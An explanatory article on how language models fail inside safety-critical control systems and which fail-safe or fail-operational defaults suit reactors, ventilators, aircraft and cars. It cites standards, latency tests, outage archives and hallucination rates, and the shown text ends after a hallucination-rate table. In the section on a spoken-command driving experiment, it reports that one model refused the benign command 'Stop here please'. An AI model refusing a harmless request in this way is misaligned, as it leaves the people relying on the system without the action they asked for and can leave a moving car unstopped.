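# Fail-safe and fail-operational defaults for language models in safety-critical control

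## What do "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" mean?

A safety-critical control system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts aircraft flight controls, train brakes, chemical plant controllers and hospital ventilators among them. A language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text and in some versions also to take in images or output actions, can be part of such a system. Its output will sometimes be wrong, late or missing, so the designer must decide in advance what the equipment does when that happens.

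Safety engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes to a safe state when something breaks, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job because other parts take over. A fail-degraded system is between the two. It continues at reduced performance, often just long enough to reach a place where it can stop. These terms are older than language models and come from work on conventional electronics, much of it in cars.

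The right response to a failure depends on the machine. Operators can shut down some chemical reactors by closing the feed valves, which makes the reaction die away. A car driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h can also stop, but stopping takes time and distance, and where the car ends up matters a great deal. Any stop in a ventilator harms a patient who cannot breathe without it.

### Hazard, risk and safe state

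Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprints the core definitions of IEC 61508. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as hot chemicals under pressure or a heavy car at speed. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare explosion and a frequent small burn can pose similar risks.

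The same standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe system can still carry some risk, and how much people tolerate depends on the setting. The National Academies give the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military service. ISO 26262 similarly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but counts only harm to people.

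A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. In the reactor, closing the feed valves when the pressure passes a limit is a safety function, but holding the temperature on target during normal production is not, even though a mistake there may drive up the pressure. Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the guidelines to ISO 26262, notes that a plant can keep its safety functions in a separate protection system, whereas engineers cannot always do this in a car, because the car's safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. If a language model gives the reactor's production controller a bad temperature target, there is still an independent pressure trip as a backup, but a model that steers a car has no backup unless the designers add one.

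*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also reports the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that the safe state is a property of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. So whether it is safe for a controller to switch itself off depends on what it was controlling.

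### Random and systematic failures

A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, and a failure is the end of the part's intended behaviour. The same event can be a failure at one level of description and a fault at another. For example, a sensor's failure is a fault in the car, which may or may not fail as a result.

A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks unpredictably, though engineers can estimate how often this happens across many copies of the part. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, and only changing that cause removes it. Software does not wear out, so ISO classes all software faults as systematic.

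A spare component protects well against random failure, since two healthy components seldom break in the same second. It does little against systematic failure because both redundant elements "would have the same faulty behavior", as the chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* puts it. When one event or root cause disables several parts at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, illustrates a version of this with two temperature sensors that check each other. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system goes to its safe state. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays under 5 °C and the check does not detect the fault.

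A language model's wrong answers are systematic failures under this classification. The model's word choice may be partly random, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. But the tendency to err comes from the model's training and design, so a second copy of the same model has the same tendency.

The older vocabulary also has a gap that matters for any learned component. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. But a model can misread a scene even when all its hardware and code work as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards in road vehicles.

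### Three regimes, and silence

ISO 26262 defines neither "fail-safe" nor "fail-operational". Stolte and colleagues reviewed the automotive literature and found many papers that use the words without any definition, and others whose definitions overlap. Their own scheme asks whether a fault is present, whether the system stays in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and how well. They write *f* for the combination of faults present and set

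- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function,
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides it,
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

They then compare the performance still available, *p*ₐ, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, that a fault-free system should deliver. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) match the regimes to terms that ISO 26262 does define, based on their own interpretation of the standard. The table shows these terms alongside the scheme.

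| Regime | Condition | Behaviour after the fault | Nearest ISO 26262 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | The function ends; the system holds a safe state | Safe state |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1, *p*ₐ < *p*ₙₒₘ | The function continues below nominal performance | Emergency operation |
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1, *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | The function continues at nominal performance or better | Redundancy, diversity |
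| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The system cannot hold a safe state | None |

A combustion engine's limp-home mode, which lets a driver finish a trip slowly, is a familiar fail-degraded design. Factory machinery has traditionally relied on cutting off the energy instead. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, proposed time-limited degraded operation to complement this approach and noted that no standard yet described such operation.

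An example from Stolte and colleagues shows that the label depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. In a steer-by-wire car, two electric motors push the steering rack, and no mechanical column joins the steering wheel to the road wheels. Suppose motor A develops a fault and its protection forces it to zero torque. Motor A is fail-safe because it has ceased to function in a defined way. The steering system is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply the full range of steering torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply only part of that range but enough to drive safely. Anyone who calls a language model "fail-safe" should likewise specify whether they mean the model, the controller around it, or the whole machine.

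The label also applies only to a particular set of faults. Automotive engineers commonly assume one fault at a time, and a system that is fail-operational for any single fault may be fail-unsafe for two. Calling a whole system fail-operational without qualification would require knowing every combination of faults that can occur in it, which Stolte and colleagues describe as "challenging to say the least". Nobody has a complete list of these combinations for a language model.

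Outside this scheme, authors use "fail-operational" loosely. Some apply it to a car that merely keeps steering until it has pulled over, which Stolte and colleagues would call fail-degraded if the car's performance had dropped. Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service. A supplier who calls a product fail-operational has therefore said little until they add how much of the function survives and for how long.

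A fail-silent part stops sending output when it is faulty, instead of sending wrong output. Stolte and colleagues leave the term out of their scheme, partly because silence from a system that should be continuously active still gives information to the parts around it. But fail-silent parts are very useful as building blocks. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, describes a fail-operational design made of two fail-silent elements. When either detects a fault in itself, the design blocks it from control and the other carries on. Another design has three computers vote and shuts out whichever one disagrees. The two-element design works only if a faulty element detects its own fault, and a language model that produces a fluent wrong instruction is not fail-silent.

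### The test for choosing a default

Stolte and colleagues report that Kopetz classifies a real-time system as fail-safe if it can detect its failures and then identify and quickly reach a safe state. For a component that might fail, this means asking whether the equipment has a safe state, whether it can reach that state without the failed component, and whether there is enough time to do so.

The reactor meets all the criteria, provided its designers have made the shutdown independent of whatever failed, for example by using valves that spring closed when power or signal is lost. The right default is then fail-safe, so the feed should stop if the language model stops responding or behaves oddly. This default applies only to the feed. If the vessel needs cooling for an hour after the feed stops, the cooling pumps cannot safely be turned off during that hour, so they need their own default.

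A ventilator has no safe stopped state while it is attached to a patient who depends on it, so some way of moving air must keep working during a fault. Ventilation therefore has to be fail-operational, or at worst fail-degraded, with a simpler breathing pattern replacing a finely adjusted one. Not every part of the ventilator has to be fail-operational, though. A language model that only suggests changes to the settings can fail harmlessly if the machine keeps the last good settings and continues pumping.

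A car is a harder case because a safe state exists, but the car has to drive there. If its steering function fails on a motorway, something else has to steer it to the hard shoulder, so the sensible default is usually a fail-degraded journey that ends in a fail-safe stop. Engineers call the stable, stopped condition at the end a minimal risk condition. ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, distinguishes this from a safe state because the risk may still be higher than people would accept, even after the car's safety mechanisms have acted.

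The safe state a car can reach depends on which of its parts still work. Becker and colleagues list possible safe states for a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. If its steering authority is limited, the system can restrict its speed or the types of road it accepts. In their example of a triple-redundant design, the car slows down and steers to the roadside after two elements fail. If all the redundant elements fail, it stops in its lane with the hazard lights on. They concede that stopping in the lane might otherwise be considered unsafe, but argue that it is better than letting a malfunctioning system keep driving at full speed.

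A design can also rely on a stop that the surroundings make impossible. Shinde and colleagues distinguish the fallback that a car's architecture is designed to provide from the fallback the car can achieve in a given scene. Their first example of a mismatch is a blocked shoulder. They propose grading both fallbacks on the same four-step scale and recording the difference, so that a car with an excellent pull-over manoeuvre gets no credit for it where there is nowhere to pull over.

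Research on automated vehicles mostly follows the fail-safe pattern for faults inside the vehicle. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and finds that designers mainly handle internal faults reactively, with mechanisms that detect a fault and then switch to a fallback. This approach assumes that the fault will be detected soon enough.

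### The time available

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the harm it can cause if nothing intervenes. ISO 26262 measures it to the start of a possible hazardous event, and takes the minimum, so the worst plausible situation sets the value. Engineers divide what happens inside the interval into detection, which runs from the fault until the system recognises it, and reaction, which runs from recognition until the system has reached a safe state. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the resulting condition:

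detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

A calculation for the motorway car, with round illustrative figures, shows how tight this can be. At 120 km/h the car covers 33 metres each second. Suppose the steering commands cease just as the road enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres. The wheels stay straight while the lane curves away, and relative to the lane the car drifts outward with an acceleration of *v*²/*r* = 33.3²/1,000, or about 1.1 m/s². A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Since the drift after *t* seconds is ½*at*², the car uses up its margin after

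*t* = √(2 × 0.85 / 1.1) ≈ 1.2 seconds,

by which time it has travelled some 40 metres.

If a monitor detects the missing commands within 0.4 seconds, and a backup controller needs another 0.5 seconds to take over and stop the drift, the total is 0.9 seconds and the car stays in its lane. If the monitor instead allows a slow model one second to answer before declaring a fault, the total is 1.5 seconds and the car leaves its lane, even though the monitor and backup both worked as designed. Waiting longer for the model leaves less time for the backup to take over and stop the drift.

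Stopping takes far longer than 1.2 seconds. At a firm but ordinary deceleration of 3 m/s², the car needs about 11 seconds and 185 metres to stop. The backup must therefore have the car under control within the fault-tolerant time interval, but the stop can take longer. ISO 26262 calls the stage between takeover and standstill "emergency operation" and gives it a separate tolerance interval, which limits how long the car may stay in that condition. A backup can take over quickly and still fail to meet this second limit, for example if it cannot steer for long enough to reach the next place to stop.

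The switch to the backup needs as much care as the backup itself. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a highly automated car in which each safety goal has its own time interval. Arbitration logic must choose correctly between the normal channel and the fallback within that interval, and it must meet the strictest automotive safety grade.

Setting the interval involves judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) observes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how. Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but it is harder to decide when the hazardous event begins. In the example above, it could begin when the wheel touches the lane marking, or only when another vehicle is close enough to hit. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues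 (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, found that current practice leaves this to subjective judgement. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, computed from distance, relative speed, acceleration and road conditions. A threshold on the score marks the onset of the hazardous event, though someone still has to choose that threshold.

Spreading a function across many components also uses up part of the interval, because the delays between them add up. Moving the computing into one central machine shortens these delays but creates a single point of failure, which the designers must then cover with redundancy.

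### SIL and ASIL

Safety standards require some safety functions to be more dependable than others. IEC 61508 uses four safety integrity levels (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction could require SIL 1, and that fly-by-wire flight controls would need SIL 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter design constraints, and each level corresponds to a numerical limit on dangerous failures. ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO says the scales are separate because IEC 61508 states a SIL in terms of probability, while an ASIL mainly sets requirements for avoiding systematic failures and adds probability targets for random hardware failures.

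An ASIL comes from three ratings of a hazardous event: how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could avert the harm. Becker and colleagues rate an event in which a lane-centring system steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the driver is not paying attention, and the car hits a rigid roadside obstacle. The injuries could be fatal, cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this kind of driving, and the inattentive driver cannot control the outcome. All three ratings are the highest available, so the event is rated ASIL D.

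An attentive driver lowers the required grade from D to B for too little steering and for an unexpected loss of the whole system, but the grade for too much steering stays at D. A system that stops working therefore has a lower grade to meet than one that steers the wrong way only while someone is watching the road.

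## What jobs do language models do in safety-critical systems?

An actuator is a part that moves or switches something, such as a valve, a motor or a brake. A language model's output can go through many steps or few before it reaches an actuator. In a cockpit, a pilot may read the model's suggestion, think about it and then move a lever. In some experimental cars, the output becomes a driving command without anyone reading it first. Fewer steps leave fewer chances to correct a wrong output. If the model produces no output, the effect depends more on what the equipment does without the model than on the number of steps.

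Some uses do not involve controlling the equipment. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) lists four automotive uses, two of which are voice recognition for infotainment and help with hazard analysis during development. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys language models in control systems and finds the strongest guarantees where the model works only at design time. For example, the model might write code for a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that runs equipment such as valves and conveyors. Engineers verify the code before installing it, and the plant then runs without the model. In the six jobs below, the model works while the equipment runs. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts similar uses into usage levels for certification.

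### Advising an operator

LeRAAT, a research prototype from Stanford University, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to advise airline pilots in a simulated Airbus A320neo (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025). When a warning sounds or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the aircraft's state, its warning messages, the weather and the nearby runways. It also retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documentation and sends everything to the model. The reply appears in a window in the cockpit, and the pilot flies the aircraft throughout.

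Schlichting and colleagues had three professional pilots fly two scenarios with advice from a language model. In the first, a fuel imbalance appeared between the wing tanks on the way from Miami to San Francisco, and the model identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the model advised landing because more systems were likely to fail if the flight continued. All three pilots valued the advice on where to divert. Those who followed the model's instructions resolved the situation faster, though the researchers caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. Two scenarios are far too few to estimate how often the advice would be wrong, and pilots may also act quickly on bad advice.

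If LeRAAT stops responding, the aircraft keeps flying and the crew still has its warnings and procedures. The pilots lose the time they spent waiting for an answer, which matters most on final approach.

### Adjusting a conventional controller

A language model can also choose the targets, limits or tuning of an ordinary controller, which still issues every command. LanguageMPC, a research system for driving, works this way. It builds on model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next few seconds and picks the commands that score best. The language model makes a high-level decision about the scene, and a matrix converts that decision into controller settings. Du and Chan cite similar research on truck platoons and ships in uncertain seas.

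They describe the arrangement with two loops. The inner loop runs every few milliseconds and the outer one, which contains the language model, every few seconds or minutes. In simplified form, the command *u* at time *t* is

*u*(*t*) = *κ*(*x*(*t*); *θ*(*t*ₖ)),

where *κ* is the conventional controller, *x* is the state of the equipment, and *θ*(*t*ₖ) stands for the settings from the model's latest successful call. The controller always works from fresh measurements, even when its settings are old. If the model's settings differ from the ideal ones by an error *δ*, and the controller's output changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the settings, then the error in the command is at most *L* × |*δ*|.

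Suppose a controller opens a steam valve by 2 percentage points for every degree that a vessel is below its target temperature. The recipe calls for a target of 80 °C, but the model sets it to 100 °C. The valve then opens as much as 40 points too far. If the designers clip every target to within 3 °C of the recipe, no model output can open the valve more than 6 points too far.

Du and Chan judge this the best trade-off between guarantees and capability among the approaches they compare for physical systems. The model interprets language and context, while the certified controller keeps the guarantees engineers have already established. A model that issues commands directly may react to more situations, but it has no such guarantees. The approach therefore suits equipment that already has a certified controller and only needs to adapt it.

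The judgement is qualitative, based on five cited works rather than a measured comparison of the approaches. The theory behind it is also incomplete. Du and Chan assume that large model errors are improbable and that the inner loop is input-to-state stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance can push it only a bounded distance off course. They call the resulting argument a design template, not a theorem. They add that researchers have largely not analysed how well these systems tolerate wrong targets, or whether they stay stable when the model switches them between modes. The bounds also have to be right, since a limit of 3 °C protects the vessel only if every temperature within it is safe.

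Du and Chan treat a failed call to the model like a lost data packet, so the last settings stay in force. The equipment keeps running, but its settings can go out of date. If rain begins, a car might still keep the following distance that the model chose for a dry road.

Language models could suggest settings for medical devices or change them automatically, but working examples are scarce. Du and Chan count medicine among the fields where computers control physical processes, but their review of these fields includes no medical devices. A ventilator can operate safely when a model that only suggests settings stops responding. But if the model changed the settings automatically, the ventilator would hold the last pressure and rate while the patient's lungs grew stiffer or recovered. The patient might then get too little air, or air at too high a pressure.

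### Planning tasks and routes

Most robots with a language model use it as a planner. The model breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into skills like grasping and lifting, and conventional software carries them out. ARRC, a research system that Du and Chan cite, also enforces limits on the robot's workspace and grip or contact forces as the robot works. In December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) presented its Alpamayo driving models as a way to guide robots through complex surroundings.

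A robot arm whose planner stops responding can finish its current movement and wait. That is harmless if the gripper is empty, but not if it holds a heavy part above someone's head. A drone waiting for its next waypoint can hover only until its battery runs low.

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a two-part foundation model used for Waymo's driverless taxis. A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to track the objects around the car. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The full-size models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

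A language model can give a self-driving car signals that Waymo calls "hints" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In the company's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space could drive past, but a hint from the language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness on their own.

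Waymo does not state what happens if the hints stop. Based on its description, the fast encoder would still feed the decoder, so the car should keep driving and avoiding obstacles, but it might pass close to the fire. Waymo also reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That figure covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and safety checks, and does not measure the language model's contribution separately.

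### Issuing control commands

Talk2Drive uses a language model to turn a driver's speech into vehicle commands. Speech recognition software transcribes the speech, the model interprets it, and the system converts the result into a script that controls the vehicle. Feakins and colleagues ran the open-source code with four language models and 30 spoken commands in a test environment, and found most of the models too slow for safe steering. If the model returns nothing, no new script runs and the vehicle carries on as before, which may be harmless after a request to change lanes but not after a request to stop.

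*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for driving, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Alpamayo needs no spoken command. It takes in several camera views and the car's recent motion, writes out reasons for a driving decision, and then produces 64 future positions spaced a tenth of a second apart. Other software has to turn this path, which covers about the next six seconds, into steering and braking.

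NVIDIA reports that its driving model had a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that only predicted paths. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a smaller successor, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes out its reasoning only when needed. The post's automatically generated summary gives a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds from camera image to path on NVIDIA's in-car computer. A car at 120 km/h travels about 6 metres in 190 milliseconds.

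Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA as running an AI system that drives end to end, from sensors to driving decisions, alongside a classical safety stack that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as part of the company's full driving stack, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. The journalist Hogan reports in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* that Alpamayo does the basic driving in Mercedes' new city assistant, inside a layer of fixed rules such as stopping at stop signs.

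According to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Mercedes is releasing this assistant to selected owners in California as early access in December 2026, and to the rest of the United States in spring 2027. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car.

If Alpamayo stopped producing paths, the car would still have the last one. At 50 km/h, that six-second path would cover about 80 metres, but the scene may have changed since the model planned it. The classical stack or the driver would have to take over well before the path ran out. Kani does not explain how the car passes control from one stack to the other.

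Outsiders have tested parts of this system, but not that handover:

- **Safety ratings.** Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. The driver-assistance tests that Kani cites cover emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, not navigation through a city.
- **Simulation.** KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a driving model with 68 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, scored ahead of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's own simulator. Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion. KE:SAI developed the smaller model, so it has a stake in the result, and it compared driving models without the classical stack.
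- **Test drives.** Hogan came away impressed from a 25-minute drive in San Francisco, on a trip that Mercedes paid for. Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, also drove there and called it "wise" to keep the driver responsible, given parts of the experience. In Berlin, La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, saw no need for anyone to take over, but a cyclist had to swerve around the car during a right turn.

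Direct control is less demanding where the equipment responds slowly. Du and Chan cite an experiment in which versions of GPT-4o controlled a greenhouse's climate. If the model stops responding, the heaters and vents can stay as they are while the temperature drifts, which usually leaves far more time to act than in a moving car. Du and Chan still consider direct control rarely suitable, and useful mainly for finding out what the models can do.

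### Watching for anomalies and choosing a fallback

People or machines may depend on a monitoring model's warnings even if the model has no direct connection to an actuator. *AviationLMM* (2026) proposes an assistant for air traffic controllers that would combine radio calls, surveillance tracks and weather data. It would flag aircraft that leave their expected path, misunderstandings on the radio and problems in the order of traffic, and propose ways to keep aircraft apart. Nobody has built it yet. If it stopped giving warnings, aircraft and controllers would carry on as before, but a controller who relied on it might take the lack of warnings to mean that all was well.

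Waymo has a monitor in service, a separate AI-based layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company does not say that the monitor is a language model. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that even the best AI models still hallucinate, producing plausible but false output.

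It is unclear how independent this validation layer is. In Waymo's 2025 description, the same decoder generates both the paths and the signals for validating them. If that decoder misreads the scene, it could also mislead the check, unless the validation layer has another source of information. Waymo also does not say whether each path needs the layer's approval or goes ahead unless the layer objects. If the layer stopped responding, the car would stop under the first rule but keep driving unchecked under the second.

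The last job is to choose what the equipment should do after something goes wrong. Du and Chan cite experimental work that combines real-time anomaly detection with replanning. LeRAAT does a version of this job when it recommends an airport or advises a crew to continue an approach, but a pilot decides.

If a language model selects the operating mode of a machine without an operator, its failure to answer is more dangerous than in the other supervisory jobs. Keeping the last setting is often reasonable for a temperature target, but the last operating mode is normal operation, which the fault may just have made unsafe. The designers therefore need a preset fallback that takes effect without an answer from the model.

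### Silence and wrong outputs compared

| Job | If the model falls silent | If its output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advising an operator | The equipment keeps running; the operator loses the advice and any time spent waiting | The operator may notice the error or act on it |
| Adjusting a conventional controller | The controller keeps its last settings, which may go out of date | The controller follows a bad target, within any limits the designers have set |
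| Planning tasks or routes | A robot finishes its current step and waits; a car with a separate fast system can keep driving | The equipment carries out the wrong task or takes a dangerous route |
| Issuing control commands | The last command or path stays in force briefly, and a backup or driver must take over | The equipment makes a dangerous movement unless a check or a person blocks it |
| Watching for anomalies | The equipment may run unprotected, or stop if it needs the monitor's approval | A missed anomaly leaves the hazard in place; a false alarm can cause a spurious trip |
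| Choosing a fallback | The equipment may stay in a mode that the fault has made unsafe, unless a preset fallback takes effect | The equipment makes an unsuitable manoeuvre, such as stopping where it needs to keep moving |

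## How does a language model fail inside a control system?

Engineers analysing a control component usually ask what happens if it sends nothing, sends its output late, sends a wrong value, or acts when nobody asked it to. These questions apply to a language model as well as to a pressure sensor. But unlike a sensor, a language model can decline a request, and its maker can replace it remotely overnight. It also reads text, so an attacker can try to give it instructions.

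### Thirty spoken commands

A small Talk2Drive experiment by Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, produced several of these failures. The researchers spoke 30 commands, ten each for highway driving, junctions and parking, into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribed each command, and a language model chose a script. The researchers repeated this with four models, none of which kept memory of earlier runs. They timed the responses and compared each choice with the one made by Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules.

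| Model | Mean delay | Distance at 100 km/h | Worst delay | Distance at 100 km/h | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 50 m | 4.6 s | 130 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 85 m | 4.5 s | 125 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 100 m | 5.2 s | 145 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 485 m | 105 s | 2,900 m | 19 of 30 |

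A car at 100 km/h covers almost 28 metres per second, and the distances above are rounded to about 5 metres. Except for Gemini's mean, the delays cover the time from the spoken command to the finished script. Speech recognition alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, so the car would travel 33 to 45 metres before the language model received any text.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview was so slow because it works through intermediate reasoning before it answers. Feakins and colleagues gave up testing the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview and concluded that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion is too broad, since NVIDIA's Alpamayo also writes out reasons and had a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. The long delays come from large general-purpose models in remote data centres, including newer ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured a delay of 3.29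 seconds before GPT-6 Astra began to answer on its quickest setting. A car at 100 km/h travels about 90 metres in that time.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. This refusal produced no script, so a moving car would have kept going. The other three models chose the stop script. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, but it was still the default in the Talk2Drive code.

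Other commands led to the wrong action. For "Slow down and move to the right lane", GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed but left out the lane change. In Claude's run, Whisper returned an empty transcript for the same command, and Claude still chose a lane change to the left. In GPT-5.2's run, Whisper transcribed one of the parking requests as Welsh. GPT-5.2 still picked the expected script, so a badly garbled transcript does not stop the system from acting.

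The agreement scores are weak evidence of which model is safest. The keyword rules mapped "Please speed up" to a left lane change, and all four models did the same, so each scored a match. With 30 commands, the gap between 17 and 21 matches could easily be due to chance. One refusal in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Each model also received a separate live reading of the commands, so the transcripts differed. Because the models ran in the cloud, their delays may also reflect network conditions and server load. Feakins and colleagues present the results as proof that these failures can happen and do not estimate how often they would happen on the road.

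### Missing and late output

A model is more likely to produce no usable output because of an outage at its supplier than because of a refusal, which is rare. *AIDA* (2026) archives disruptions at 30 AI providers between January 2025 and October 2026. It lists 303 incidents for Anthropic, totalling 838 hours, and 175 for OpenAI, totalling 887 hours, counting only those that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. If no incidents at the same company overlapped, each company had one under way for between 5% and 6% of the period. Often only some requests fail during an incident, so these totals include hours of partial outage. The archive lists only 31 hours for the French company Mistral, but a supplier that publishes fewer notices also looks more reliable.

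Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* relies largely on user complaints. In early September 2026 it listed 22 incidents for ChatGPT over twelve months, with about 22 hours of downtime, or 0.3% of the year. This percentage is based on complaints about a consumer app and the other on notices about developer services, which helps explain why they are so far apart. A designer can't tell from either one what share of a particular system's requests would go without a usable answer.

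A backup model from the same supplier may fail at the same moment. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported elevated errors across its current Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2. According to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), the service took 78 minutes to look normal again. This was a common-cause failure, because a system that switched from one Claude model to another would have met the same errors. Four days earlier, OpenAI had a 56-minute problem, but the notice quoted in IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026) named only GPT-6 Luna, so another OpenAI model might have worked as a backup.

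*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in language model services into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model). Spare machines help when hardware breaks, but not when every machine loads the same bad configuration.

A failed request can also look like a successful one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examines how different companies host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some hosts sent an error message with the standard web code for success. Others sent an empty reply or put a description of the error in the text stream where the answer should have been. Control software that checks only the success code could pass such an error message on as the model's output.

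Because a language model can answer too late, the control software needs a deadline. Once it passes, the software should start the fallback and discard any later answer. Otherwise, a command to move right could take effect after another car has filled the gap. The deadline has to suit the equipment, even if the model often misses it. GPT-5.2's mean delay in the Talk2Drive test was 3.1 seconds, so a two-second deadline would probably have rejected most of its answers. A deadline long enough for Gemini's slowest answer would have let a car travel almost three kilometres before the fallback started.

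### Wrong output that looks right

In a fail-silent design, a faulty part must stop sending output, and engineers have simple ways to arrange this for conventional electronics. A watchdog timer cuts off a computer that misses its regular signal. Other checks reject corrupted data or values outside a permitted range. A language model's wrong answer can still get through, because it can arrive on time, uncorrupted and within the permitted range.

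Suppose an operator asks the model to keep a vessel at 80 °C until a reaction finishes and then cool it to 60 °C. The model overlooks the condition and sets 60 °C immediately. Its answer arrives on time and in the right format, and 60 °C is a normal temperature for this vessel, so no check fails and the backup never starts. A second copy of the model might make the same mistake.

Control software is much easier to design when a model admits it does not know, because the software can treat the admission as missing output. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test measures how often models guess instead. It now has 3,000 factual questions on a broad range of subjects, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions that a model does not answer correctly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini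 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Published | Guesses when it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
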